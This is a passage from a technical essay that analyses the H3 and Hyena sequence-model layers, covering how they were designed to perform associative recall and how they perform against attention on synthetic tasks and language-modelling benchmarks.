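With 500 test sequences, H3's 99.8% means one wrong answer. GSS scored 6.8% on the induction task, which is 34 right answers. Guessing would give about 25, so GSS had learned little or nothing. S4D was right about a third of the time.

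H3 also handled sequences longer than those it was trained on. After training on associative recall with 20-token sequences, it scored 98.4% on 40-token sequences. This is a modest test of memory because, if the number of keys stays at four, the model has to remember the values for longer but doesn't have to remember more of them. Hyena's designers later used longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and multi-query associative recall requires the model to recall the values of many keys in one sequence.

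The comparison has two weaknesses. All models used the same learning rate and weight decay, whereas Ba and colleagues had searched for good settings. The scores also lack any measure of variation between training runs. Neither problem is likely to explain the difference between 6.8% and 100%, but better settings might have closed part of the smaller gap between 86% and 99.8%.

### Two missing abilities

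Fu and colleagues inferred that existing SSMs lacked two abilities that attention has: remembering tokens that appear after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence.

The induction task gives good evidence that the models are weak at remembering. The marker is always the same, so the model doesn't have to compare tokens, but it must recall the token after the marker, which can be at almost any distance from the end. A time-invariant SSM weights earlier tokens by distance alone, so a single layer cannot favour the token after the marker over its neighbours. The models had to work around this with their second layer and their MLPs. GSS failed, and S4D mostly failed.

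The evidence that SSMs cannot compare tokens is weaker, because 86% is a high score for a model without that ability. A model that ignored the final key could do no better than 25% if every key had a different value. If each key's value were drawn at random, some keys would share a value, and a model that always named the most widely shared one would be right about 53% of the time when all four keys had appeared. S4D and GSS scored far above both figures, so they must have used the final key in most cases, which means they could compare tokens, though unreliably.

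It is also unclear what went wrong in the other cases, because a model that fails either to remember values or to compare keys gives a wrong answer. S4D did much better on associative recall than on the induction task, although the induction task seems to require less. This is probably because recall had only four possible answers and, if the scored task followed the formal version, gave the model more than one chance to learn them, while the marker in the induction task gives it only one. A sequence of 20 tokens has room for about nine pairs, so with four keys the average key appears about twice before the question.

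A two-layer S4D model should in principle be able to solve associative recall completely. The previous token is always one step back, so the first SSM layer can place a copy of it beside the current one. The MLP that follows can then detect combinations such as "a, then 2". With four keys and four values, there are only sixteen of these. The second SSM layer can add up the detections over the whole sequence, and the last MLP can select the one that belongs to the final key. This solution has to track every possible pair, so it would become impractical with a larger vocabulary. With this small vocabulary, though, the score reflects what S4D learned from 5,000 examples, which may be well short of what it can represent.

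Fu and colleagues were inconsistent about how much they had shown. In their introduction, they present the tasks as showing an expressivity gap between SSMs and attention, but next to the results they wrote only that the failures suggest SSMs "may not have the expressivity for general language". The evidence better supports the cautious claim. Still, a layer that gets one answer in seven wrong with only a few keys could easily do worse on a novel with dozens of characters.

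The intermediate scores are also a poor guide to performance on real text. S4D beat GSS on both tasks, but GSS had the lower perplexity on OpenWebText in the same paper. Both were well behind the transformer, and the tests did separate attention from these older SSMs, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

### The claim about in-context learning

Fu and colleagues justified their choice of tasks by citing Anthropic's work. They wrote that Olsson and colleagues argue that the ability to solve these tasks, or variants of them, "accounts for the majority of the in-context learning capability of Transformers". The summary is recognisable but differs from the original in several ways.

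The H3 paper leaves out how uncertain Olsson and colleagues were, especially about large models, so it makes the matter seem more settled than it was.

The summary also describes an ability instead of the mechanism Olsson and colleagues proposed. They proposed that certain heads produce most in-context learning, and they expected those heads to do more than copy exact repetitions. Fu and colleagues' tasks require only exact matches. The phrase "variants of" allows for looser matching, but neither task tests it. A model could score 100% on both and still be unable to use an English sentence to predict its French translation.

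"In-context learning" also means different things in the two papers. Fu and colleagues described their tasks as imitating a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input, which suggests few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues had deliberately measured the fall in loss between early and late tokens instead. Associative recall fits this second measure better because the correct value is always somewhere in the sequence, as a character's surname is in a novel, whereas a few-shot prompt often asks for an answer that doesn't appear in it.

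The tasks were still a reasonable choice for designing a layer. Fu and colleagues needed a simple operation that plausibly helps with language, that attention performs perfectly, and that existing SSMs perform badly. Exact recall met these conditions, and the tasks were small enough that the researchers could train a model for every new design.

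## How the H3 layer was built to recall

Fu and colleagues built H3 to remember tokens and compare them, two abilities they had found missing in older SSMs, while keeping the efficiency of an SSM. In their 2023 blog post *H3*, Fu, Dao and colleagues described the layer as "designed explicitly to solve associative recall".

### From linear attention to H3

Fu and colleagues started from linear attention. If the query, key and value are single numbers and the normalising vector $z$ is left out, its output is

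$$o_i = \phi(q_i) \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\, v_j.$$

The sum is already a very simple SSM, whose state is a running total and whose input at each step is $\phi(k_j) v_j$. The query comes in only afterwards, as a multiplication. Fu and colleagues replaced $\phi(k)$ with the output of one SSM and the running total with another, which gives

$$o = q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(k) \odot v\big).$$

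Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are whole sequences, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. H3 gets its name from its two SSMs, each of which is called a "hungry hippo".

In the shift SSM, the matrix $A$ moves every entry of the state down by one place, so $(a, b, c)$ becomes $(0, a, b)$. If $B$ writes each new input into the first place, the state always holds the last $m$ inputs:

$$x_i = (u_i, u_{i-1}, \dots, u_{i-m+1}).$$

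The vector $C$ then takes a weighted combination of these. With $C = (0, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the output is the previous input. A diagonal SSM like S4D cannot do this exactly for arbitrarily long sequences, because its filter is a sum of powers and cannot be nonzero one step back and zero at every earlier step. With enough terms, it can come close on a short sequence. According to the blog post, the shift SSM is critical for comparing tokens, and S4 cannot learn it.

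The diagonal SSM provides the long memory. It is initialized with the same values as S4D, and each coordinate of its state fades at its own learned rate. A coordinate with a decay factor of exactly 1 does not fade, so it keeps a running total of its inputs.

If the shift SSM returns exactly the previous key and the diagonal SSM keeps an exact total, the layer computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} q_i\, k_{j-1}\, v_j.$$

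H3 uses $k_{j-1}$ where linear attention uses $k_j$. Because of this one-position shift, a query that matches an earlier token retrieves the token after it, as an induction head does.

The two multiplications act as gates. The first, between the shifted key and the value, lets a value into memory only if the right key came just before it. The second, between the query and the memory, outputs the value only when the key appears again.

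In a trained layer whose diagonal SSM has filter $f$, the weight of $v_j$ in output $i$ is $q_i f_{i-j} k_{j-1}$ if the shift is exactly one place. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) describes the table of these weights as a surrogate attention matrix. It is the product of a diagonal matrix of queries, a matrix that depends only on distance, and a diagonal matrix of keys. The weight still depends on distance, as in any time-invariant SSM, but the query and key now also scale it according to the contents of the tokens. The two SSMs remain time-invariant, so the model can still train with FFT convolutions.

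The full layer splits its $d$-dimensional vectors into heads of size $d_h$. Within a head, it multiplies every coordinate of the shifted key by every coordinate of the value and sends each of the $d_h^2$ products through a diagonal SSM. For small, fixed $d_h$, computation grows as $d^2 N + d N \log N$.

### Four keys, four values, four heads

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues give explicit weights that let a single H3 layer solve associative recall for the key tokens k1 to k4 and the value tokens v1 to v4. Each token has a vector of eight numbers, which the layer splits into four heads of two numbers each.

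The query and key projections assign each key token to its own head. For k1, both the query and the key are (1, 1) in head 1 and zero in the other heads. For k2, they are (1, 1) in head 2 and zero in the others, and so on. Value tokens have queries and keys of zero. The value projection writes a binary code into all four heads: (0, 0) for v1, (0, 1) for v2, (1, 0) for v3 and (1, 1) for v4. Key tokens have a value of (0, 0). The shift SSM shifts its input by exactly one position, and the diagonal SSM keeps an exact running total.

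For the sequence k1 v3 k2 v2 k1, the correct answer is v3, and the layer goes through these steps:

| Position | Token | First gate opens in | Value code | Total in head 1 | Total in head 2 | Second gate opens in | Output of that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k1 | no head | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | head 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | v3 | head 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | no head | none |
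| 3 | k2 | no head | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | head 2 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | v2 | head 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | no head | none |
| 5 | k1 | no head | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | head 1 | (1, 0) |

At position 2, the shifted key is that of k1, which is (1, 1) in head 1. The first gate multiplies it by the code for v3, which adds (1, 0) to head 1's total. The other heads multiply the same code by zero. At position 4, the code for v2 is added to head 2's total in the same way, and head 1's total does not change. The query at the last position is (1, 1) in head 1 and zero elsewhere, so the output contains only head 1's total, (1, 0), which is the code for v3.

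If k1 v3 had occurred twice, the output would be (2, 0), so the decoder has to ignore the scale. Fu and colleagues do not specify the decoder, but one is easy to find. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two output numbers, each summed over the heads. The scores $0.5 - a - b$ for v1, $b - a$ for v2, $a - b$ for v3 and $a + b - 0.5$ for v4 always rank the correct value first.

The construction depends on each key having a single value within a sequence. For k1 v3 k1 v2 k1, head 1 would add (1, 0) and (0, 1) to get (1, 1), and the decoder would output v4, which is not in the sequence. A different code could avoid that mistake, and a total that fades over time would give more weight to the more recent value. But the rate of fading does not depend on the input, so the layer cannot erase an old value when a new one arrives.

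### The cost of one head per key

Every key needs its own head, so the memory in this construction grows with the number of possible keys, even if a sequence contains only two of them. With $K$ keys and $V$ values, the layer needs about $K \log_2 V$ coordinates, which is 8 in the example. If any of 10,000 tokens could be a key or a value, the layer would need about 140,000, while the largest H3 model had vectors of 2,560 numbers. A layer can save space by giving different keys overlapping codes, but then a query for one key also retrieves part of another's value, as in linear attention.

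A trained H3 layer has a fixed amount of memory, however long the text is. In the pure H3 language models, Fu and colleagues used heads of size 8 and SSM states of 64 numbers, so the diagonal SSMs store 8 × 64 = 512 numbers for each of the $d$ coordinates. A standard attention layer of the same width stores two numbers per coordinate for every token, a key and a value. The H3 memory is therefore about as large as an attention cache for 256 tokens. In the hybrid models, which combine H3 with attention, the heads have size 1, so the memory of an H3 layer is about as large as a cache for 32 tokens.

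This was enough for H3 to pass the recall tests in Fu and colleagues' paper almost perfectly. On a harder version of associative recall described in the blog post, with 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 20, H3 scored 99.1%, while S4D fell to 20.1% and GSS to 27.1%. S4D had scored 86% on the easier version, so most of its apparent ability to recall depended on the small vocabulary.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to recall one of 32 pairs, with 8,192 possible keys and values. They tried vectors of 16 to 256 numbers and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. H3's average probability for the correct answer never exceeded 1.8%, whereas attention's reached about 100% with vectors of 32 numbers or more. H3 could not use one head per key, because there were far more possible keys than coordinates.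 The experiment does not settle whether training missed a better arrangement. Either way, the four-key proof is not a good guide to what a trained H3 layer can do with a realistic vocabulary.

### The same steps in two attention layers

The two-layer attention model that Fu and colleagues sketched for associative recall, following Olsson and colleagues, goes through the steps of the induction circuit. In the first layer, the query at position $i$ is the code for position $i-1$, and each key is the code for its own position, so the table of attention weights approximates a shift matrix. The second layer does the matching and copying of an induction head. Each step has a counterpart in H3, except the softmax:

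| Step | Two attention layers | One H3 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the previous token next to the current one | First layer attends one place back | Shift SSM |
| Keep earlier pairs | Keys and values remain separate | Diagonal SSM adds their products to a total |
| Compare the current token with earlier keys | Dot product of query and key | Query multiplies the stored products |
| Suppress the keys that do not match | Softmax | No separate step |
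| Return the token after the match | Weighted average of the values | Whatever passes the second gate |

The first row is the closest match. The shift SSM acts as the previous-token head, but the designers built it in, so the model does not have to learn it during training. It resembles the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer models even more closely. A shift SSM with a state of two numbers computes $c_1 k_j + c_2 k_{j-1}$, and smeared keys are the special case where both coefficients are positive and sum to one. Arora and colleagues cite both the smeared-key experiment and the H3 paper as earlier signs that short convolutions help a model associate keys with values.

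The other rows match less well. Like linear attention, H3 adds the key-value pairs together before the query arrives. This is harmless in the four-key construction because every wrong key is multiplied by exactly zero. But when keys overlap, H3 has no softmax to pick out the best match.

Fu and colleagues call H3 "loosely inspired by linear attention", which supplied the queries, keys and values, the two multiplications and the running sum. They also compare the multiplications to the gates in LSTMs. They write that work on how transformers function internally, including that of Elhage and colleagues, "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". The main addition to linear attention was the shift SSM, the part of H3 that most resembles the induction circuit.

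### Perplexity on OpenWebText

Fu and colleagues tested whether a layer designed for recall would help with real text by adding it to the controlled comparison on OpenWebText, at about 125 million parameters, in which S4D and GSS had trailed the transformer. They also trained two hybrids that used attention in the second layer and in one layer near the middle, and SSM layers everywhere else.

| Model | Perplexity |
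|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without any attention, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 perplexity points between GSS and the transformer. This is good evidence that the new layer is better for language than the older SSMs, but weaker evidence that recall is the reason, because H3 differs from GSS in several ways, including the extra gate, the short filter on the keys and the larger memory. Removing these parts one at a time and measuring perplexity would have separated their effects.

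GSS had failed the induction task, and without attention it was 3.0 points worse than H3. When both models had two attention layers, the difference shrank to 0.2 points, and the GSS hybrid also beat the transformer. A likely explanation is that the attention layers handled the recall. Two are enough for an induction circuit, and even one might be, since an SSM layer can supply the previous token. If the attention layers do handle recall, the other layers do not need to be good at it, and much of what H3 was designed for is redundant in a hybrid.

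This fits Fu and colleagues' diagnosis that older SSMs lacked something attention provides, because adding a little attention removed the whole deficit. But it undermines their use of the hybrids as evidence for H3. They argued that the hybrids' success on real text suggests closing the gap on the artificial languages carries over to language modelling, but the GSS hybrid did almost as well without closing that gap. Mehta and colleagues had already found that a few attention layers improve GSS, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the idea was not new.

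The H3 hybrid's advantage over a transformer depended on the text. When both were trained on books from PG-19, the hybrid had a perplexity of 16.2 and the transformer 17.0. On WikiText-103 the two were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 18.6.

### Larger hybrids

Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. Each hybrid had 12 to 32 layers, two of which were attention layers. They compared the hybrids with existing transformers, mainly GPT-Neo, an open family of models also trained on the Pile.

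| Parameters | GPT-Neo, perplexity on the Pile | H3 hybrid, perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 355 million | no model of this size | 7.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The hybrids also had lower perplexity on OpenWebText and WikiText-103 without further training. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 10.6 on WikiText-103 and GPT-Neo 11.5. This comparison is less controlled than the one on OpenWebText, because different groups trained the models with different recipes. Fu and colleagues did train their own transformer on the Pile, but only at 125 million parameters and for much less time. The hybrid was ahead by 0.9 points after 5 billion tokens, 0.6 after 10 billion and 0.5 after 15 billion. This shrinking lead may not last through a long training run, though three measurements are too few to tell.

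They also tested the models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, taking as each model's answer the permitted option to which it assigned the highest probability. With no examples in the prompt, the largest hybrid averaged 56.8%, against 55.5% for OPT, a family of transformers from Meta, and 54.6% for GPT-Neo. It was best or tied for best on five of the eight tasks. With three examples in the prompt, the hybrid averaged 55.5%, OPT 53.0% and GPT-Neo 51.9%.

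Adding examples lowered the average score of all three models, and of every other hybrid and transformer in the comparison. These results support the claim that the hybrids were competitive with transformers of their size, but they are poor evidence that H3 can learn a task from its prompt. Examples did help when the models had to write out an answer. Without examples, the hybrids often produced long, irrelevant text, and the smallest one averaged 28.8%. With three examples it reached 50.5%, which Fu and colleagues attributed to the examples showing the expected format.

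The results for H3 without attention are in an appendix, and they are much worse. All the models below have 125 million parameters:

| Model | SuperGLUE average, no examples | SuperGLUE average, three examples | ReCoRD, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 15.8 |
| OPT | 50.1 | 47.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-Neo | 50.8 | 47.2 | 39.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 53.9 | 53.7 | 55.0 |

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. On MultiRC, a reading task with yes-or-no answers, pure H3 scored 4.6% with no examples in the prompt. That is so low that a problem with the answer format seems more likely than a lack of understanding. Without MultiRC, pure H3's average rises to 45.6%, still below GPT-Neo's 49.4% on the same seven tasks.

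Of the eight tasks, ReCoRD is probably the most like associative recall, because the model reads a news passage and has to fill a gap in a sentence with a name from the passage. Pure H3 scored about a third of what the transformers did, and the version with two attention layers scored higher than either transformer. Pure H3 was built for recall and its perplexity on web text was only 0.4 points behind a transformer's, but it was apparently poor at finding names in a real passage. This is one small model on one task, and ReCoRD also requires the model to understand the sentence. Still, it is the paper's most direct check of whether success on the recall tests carries over to recall in language, and pure H3 did badly on it.

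### Speed and context length

The hybrids generated text faster than transformers. Fu and colleagues compared models of 1.3 billion parameters on an A100, continuing 64 texts at once by 128 tokens each:

| Prompt length | Transformer, tokens per second | H3 hybrid, tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,340 | 1,980 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 770 | 1,580 | 2.1 |
| 1,536 | 520 | 1,240 | 2.4 |

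The hybrid keeps a key-value cache for only two of its 24 layers, so longer prompts slow it down less than they slow the transformer.

FFT convolutions use the hardware inefficiently, so training needed more work. Together AI's *FlashConv* (2023) describes the software that Fu and colleagues wrote to fix this. At first the convolution was slower than FlashAttention, an optimised implementation of attention, on texts shorter than about 2,000 tokens. Part of the delay came from writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. FlashConv runs all the steps in one program and keeps these results in the small, fast memory on the chip, which lowered the threshold to about 1,000 tokens. It also splits the FFT into small matrix multiplications. This takes more operations, but they can run on the GPU's specialised matrix units, which lowered the threshold to about 512. Sequences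 of more than a few thousand tokens do not fit in the fast memory, so FlashConv cuts them into chunks and passes the SSM's state from the end of one chunk to the start of the next. This gives exactly the same output as one long convolution. On very long sequences, FlashConv ran up to 35 times faster than FlashAttention.

The speed tests went up to 32,000 tokens, but Fu and colleagues trained the language models on sequences of only 1,024 tokens for OpenWebText and 2,048 for the Pile. They used the OpenWebText setup for PG-19 too, although its books are far longer. The longest text in the generation test was 1,664 tokens. H3 did process longer sequences in tasks where the model gives one label to a whole recording. It detected seizures in brain recordings of 12,000 time steps better than the other networks they tried, on sequences for which a transformer ran out of memory. It also came within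 half a point of S4 at classifying spoken words from 16,000 audio samples. For text, Fu and colleagues showed that H3 could process a long context efficiently, but they did not test whether a model could use a name that last appeared 10,000 tokens earlier.

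## How Hyena generalised H3 and lengthened the test

H3 came close to a transformer on web text but needed two attention layers to beat it. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to do without those two layers. The group included Fu, Dao and Ré from the H3 paper. In a blog post about the work, Poli and colleagues explain that a new architecture is hard to judge while its design is still changing. They therefore looked for differences between layers on artificial tasks that ran in a few minutes at most. The main task was again associative recall, which they eventually extended from H3's 20 tokens to 131,000.

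### Three properties of attention

Poli and colleagues report that recall, induction and similar tasks led them to three properties of attention that go with good performance.

One property is data control. Many layers multiply a sequence of values $v$ by a table of weights $A$, so that $y = Av$. In a convolution, training fixes one table for every text. Attention has data control because it computes the table from its input $u$, which gives $y = A(u)\,v$. Associative recall needs an input-dependent table because the answer may be 3 tokens back in one sequence and 15 in the next, and a fixed table cannot retrieve both.

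Another property is that the number of parameters does not depend on text length. Attention's query, key and value matrices are the same size for 100 tokens as for 100,000. By contrast, a convolution that stores every value of its filter as a parameter needs more parameters the further back it reaches.

The last is unrestricted context, meaning that the layer can connect any two tokens however far apart they are, apart from the causal mask.

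H3 has all three of these properties. Its gates give it data control, and its SSM filters can reach any distance with a fixed number of parameters. The properties therefore do not explain why H3 fell short of attention, and any advantage of Hyena over H3 must come from how well each layer implements them.

Poli and colleagues also wrote that there was growing evidence that attention uses only a small part of its quadratic capacity for language. They cited Olsson and colleagues and the H3 paper, neither of which measured this directly, though the H3 hybrids show that a model can work without most of its attention layers. An induction head also puts most of its weight on a few tokens, but it finds them by comparing its query with every key. The small number of useful matches does not show that a method with less computation could find them.

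### The Hyena operator

A Hyena layer of order $P$ starts with $P+1$ projections of its input, a value sequence $v$ and the gates $x^1, \dots, x^P$. Each projection also goes through a short convolution, usually over three tokens. The layer then alternates long convolutions with gates:

$$z^1 = v, \qquad z^{n+1}_i = x^n_i\,(h^n * z^n)_i \quad (n = 1, \dots, P), \qquad y = z^{P+1}.$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, and each $h^n$ is a learned filter as long as the text. Poli and colleagues never needed an order above 3.

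With order 1, the layer computes $y = x^1 \odot (h^1 * v)$, one long convolution followed by one gate. This is the core of a Gated State Space layer if the filter comes from an SSM. With order 2, it computes

$$y = x^2 \odot \big(h^2 * (x^1 \odot (h^1 * v))\big).$$

To get H3, let $h^1$ be the filter of the shift SSM and $h^2$ that of the diagonal SSM, and use H3's key, value and query for $v$, $x^1$ and $x^2$. The key and value have swapped names, but the operations are the same. If $h^1$ shifts by exactly one place and $h^2$ keeps a running total, the output is

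$$y_i = x^2_i \sum_{j \le i} x^1_j\, v_{j-1},$$

which is H3's recall formula in the new notation. The match is exact only for H3 with heads of size 1, because Hyena has no counterpart to larger heads.

Hyena adds short convolutions to H3's design, which let every projection include the two preceding tokens. These convolutions serve the same function as the previous-token head, allowing a Hyena layer to place a key beside its value without using a long filter.

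The same computation can be written as a product of matrices:

$$y = D^P S^P \cdots D^2 S^2 D^1 S^1 v.$$

Each $S^n$ holds the filter $h^n$ and has the same number all along any diagonal, because a convolution weights tokens by distance alone. Each $D^n$ has the gate values $x^n$ on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without the gates, the whole product would collapse into a single convolution. For order 2, the weight of token $j$ in output $i$ is

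$$A_{ij} = x^2_i \sum_{m=j}^{i} h^2_{i-m}\, x^1_m\, h^1_{m-j}.$$

The first filter carries token $j$ forward to every position $m$ up to $i$. The gate at $m$ sets how much of it passes, the second filter carries that amount to $i$, and the last gate scales the total. The weights therefore depend on the text, although both filters are the same for every text.

This table has the same role as attention's table, but Hyena, like H3, doesn't use a softmax, so the entries can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

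The layer never builds the table. It applies the filters with fast Fourier transforms, so the cost for $N$ tokens and vectors of size $d$ is

$$O\big(P\,d\,N\,(\log_2 N + d)\big).$$

The $\log_2 N$ term comes from the long convolutions and the $d$ term from the projections. At 65,536 tokens, $\log_2 N$ is 16, while the corresponding factor in attention is 65,536.

### Filters from a small network

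H3's filters come from SSMs, which restricts their shape. In Hyena, a small neural network generates the filter from the distance $t$:

$$h_t = \text{Window}(t) \cdot \text{FFN}\big(\text{PositionalEncoding}(t)\big).$$

To find the weight of a token 500 steps back, the layer gives the network the position 500 and its sines and cosines at several frequencies. The network returns one number for each channel (each coordinate of the token vectors), and the window scales these numbers. Storing a filter of 131,072 values for each of 64 channels would take 8.4 million parameters, while a network of the width used in the recall tests needs a few thousand.

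The window decays exponentially with distance, at a different rate in each channel, so some filters start out short and others long. A constant added to the window keeps distant weights from being forced to zero. The network uses sine functions instead of the usual nonlinearities because ordinary networks tend to learn smooth functions, and a smooth filter cannot single out one position from its neighbours. Poli and colleagues also found that perplexity in language modelling differed by up to 5% depending on how the filters were initialized, and that overly smooth filters trained more slowly and ended up worse.

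### Recall at 131,000 tokens

Fu and colleagues tested recall with a vocabulary of 10 tokens. Poli and colleagues argued that a test with such a small vocabulary shows only whether a layer's structure allows recall at all. They raised the vocabulary to up to 40 tokens and the sequence length to 131,000. They also tested majority voting, counting, learning a linear function from examples, and addition, but most of their published results are for recall.

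Every model had two layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and trained for 200 passes over 2,000 sequences. With a vocabulary of 30, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | 30,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Transformer with FlashAttention | 32.4 | 26.7 | out of memory |
| RWKV | 12.4 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| H3 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| GSS | 5.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
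| AFT-conv | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

RWKV is a recurrent language model without attention, and AFT-conv combines gating with a single convolution whose filter values are ordinary parameters. A transformer with standard attention ran out of memory at all three lengths. Poli and colleagues concluded that, of these layers, only Hyena could solve the task, and that this challenges the view that only transformers can do difficult in-context learning.

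Their appendix makes the comparison with transformers look much less decisive. According to the appendix, transformers can solve recall on longer sequences if they fit in memory and have enough training examples, but they struggle with 2,000 examples. The score of 32.4% therefore shows that the transformer learned poorly from this dataset. An attention layer can represent the solution, since an induction circuit performs it. At 2,048 tokens, with the same vocabulary and number of examples, the transformer scored 92%.

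### How far back the answer was

The appendix also states that long prompts contain many copies of each key-value pair. Each sequence is made up of random draws from its own random dictionary of pairs. A prompt of 131,072 tokens has room for about 65,500 pairs but at most 30 different keys. The model can therefore take its answer from the latest copy, which is usually close to the end.

The paper does not specify how many of the 30 tokens serve as keys, so let $K$ be that number. If each pair in the prompt is an independent, uniform draw, the latest copy of the queried key is on average $K$ pairs back, or $2K$ tokens. The chance that the key does not occur in the last $r$ pairs is $(1 - 1/K)^r$.

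| | 15 keys | 30 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each pair in the prompt | about 4,400 | about 2,200 |
| Average distance to the latest copy | 30 tokens | 60 tokens |
| Chance that it is more than 250 tokens back | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| Chance that it is more than 1,000 tokens back | practically zero | about 1 in 20 million |

On these assumptions, a model that read only the last 1,000 tokens could answer almost every question. Hyena's 97.2% shows that it can train on very long sequences and still pick out the right pair, which is difficult, but not that it can recall something it read once, 100,000 tokens earlier.

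Poli and colleagues viewed the repetition more favourably, because a model that uses tokens from further back has more copies to learn from. They also noted that a larger vocabulary increases the distance between copies. But with 40 keys, the average distance would still be only 80 tokens.

If the answer is so close, forgetting is unlikely to be the main reason the other models failed. Another experiment makes this clearer. Poli and colleagues kept the order-2 Hyena operator and changed only the way it gets its filters. At 131,072 tokens and a vocabulary of 30, the scores were:

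| Filter | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Hyena: network with decaying window, plus short filters | 97.2% |
| CKConv: network alone | 14.3% |
| S4 state space model | 0.6% |
| Transfer function, a generalisation of SSM filters | 0.5% |
| Ordinary convolution with 64 stored values | 0.5% |
| FNO: filter stored as frequencies | 0.3% |

The ordinary convolution reaches only 63 tokens back in a single step. By the same estimate, the latest copy is within that range in 65% to 88% of cases, yet the model got almost nothing right. CKConv used a network of the same size as Hyena's, so the 83-point difference must come from the decaying window and the short filters. A window that favours recent tokens may have helped because the nearest copy was recent.

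The lowest scores are also below chance. Guessing among 30 tokens would score 3.3%, and guessing only among possible answers would score at least that. A model that scores 0.1% has not learned which tokens can be answers, which suggests failed training more than limited memory. Poor settings could be partly responsible, because all the models in the first table shared one set of training settings, and all except Hyena kept the design defaults from their own largest experiments.

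Linderman Lab, which developed the S5 state space model, tested whether the network-generated filters were necessary. In its code repository, *S5*, the lab reports that an order-2 Hyena operator with S5 filters, trained on the same task at 131,000 tokens, averaged 97.2% over ten runs, the same as Hyena's published score. The lab points out that this model is essentially H3 with a different SSM. H3's published score was 0.6%, so the result shows that an SSM filter can be good enough for the task and that H3's failure does not extend to all gated SSMs. The experiment does not isolate the cause of that failure, because the new model also differed from H3 in its short convolutions and its code. It suggests that the long recall test measures how easily a particular version of a layer trains, as well as what the layer can represent.

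### One layer without an explanation

Poli and colleagues normally used two layers because the transformer circuits that Elhage and colleagues studied need two. They then found that one Hyena layer with vectors of 64 numbers could solve recall completely, even with a vocabulary of 40. The paper doesn't give the sequence length for this test. The result is a little surprising because their two-layer model scored 85% with the same vocabulary at 2,048 tokens.

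The proof for H3 implies that a single gated layer can perform recall, but the construction in that proof would probably not fit in this layer, which had 64 coordinates. With one head per key, the construction would need about 86 if half of the 40 tokens were keys and half were values. The trained layer probably used overlapping codes or some other method.

Poli and colleagues left the mechanism for future work. They plotted the weight tables of trained Hyena language models on short texts, including "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", a string from earlier work on induction heads. They saw patterns characteristic of attention, but did not remove or change any part of the model to test what those patterns do. Arora and colleagues later used such interventions on a version of recall that Hyena failed.

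So researchers had trained a new layer to reproduce the behaviour of a circuit they understood fairly well, without knowing how the new layer did it. This matters for Anthropic's original purpose because a model built this way might behave like a transformer and still need to be reverse-engineered from scratch.

### Recall and loss on the Pile

The tasks were useful for design only if success on them went with success on text. To check, Poli and colleagues compared recall at 2,048 tokens with the loss of five models on the Pile after training on 5 billion tokens. The last four columns give the percentage of correct answers for each vocabulary size:

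| Model | Loss on the Pile | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 2.59 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 85 |
| Transformer | 2.59 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 82 |
| H3 | 2.69 | 92 | 60 | 13 | 10 |
| AFT-conv | 3.57 | 55 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Ordinary convolution | 4.21 | 32 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

Models with better recall never had a higher loss. If recall and loss were unrelated, five models would line up this well about once in 60 tries, allowing either order for the tied transformer and Hyena. This suggests a link, but the models are not a random sample. Two of them are weak at everything, and a layer that is easy to train could do well on both measures even if recall contributed little to the loss. Poli and colleagues wrote in the paper that the tasks may be "potentially predictive of performance at scale", but claimed only "some correlation" in the blog post.

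Unexpectedly, the table shows that recall tracks the loss most closely on the easiest version of the test. The correlation coefficient between recall and loss is close to −1 with a vocabulary of 10, about −0.92 with 20, and about −0.69 with 30 or 40. With a vocabulary of 30, H3 scored almost the same as AFT-conv, although its loss was 0.88 lower. It scored 85 points below Hyena, although its loss was only 0.10 higher (a perplexity of 14.7 for H3 against 13.3 for Hyena). The harder tests still put the models in roughly the right order, but the size of a gap in recall is a poor guide to the size of the gap in language modelling performance.

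The best argument for the tests is how Hyena was developed. Its designers refined the filters on recall, and the resulting layer then matched a transformer on text without using attention. This is closer to a real prediction than a correlation among existing models would be. But Hyena also did well where recall seems less relevant. In an image classifier, it matched attention at 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and came within 0.2 points of it when the images were cut into smaller patches. Poli and colleagues took this as a sign that the tasks may be informative beyond language, though Hyena could equally be a good general-purpose layer for reasons the recall tests don't measure.

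The five models differ in their gates and filters as well as in recall, so the table cannot show which difference lowered the loss. One could separate these explanations by training versions of a single layer that differ in recall but in little else, and comparing their losses.

### Perplexity and compute

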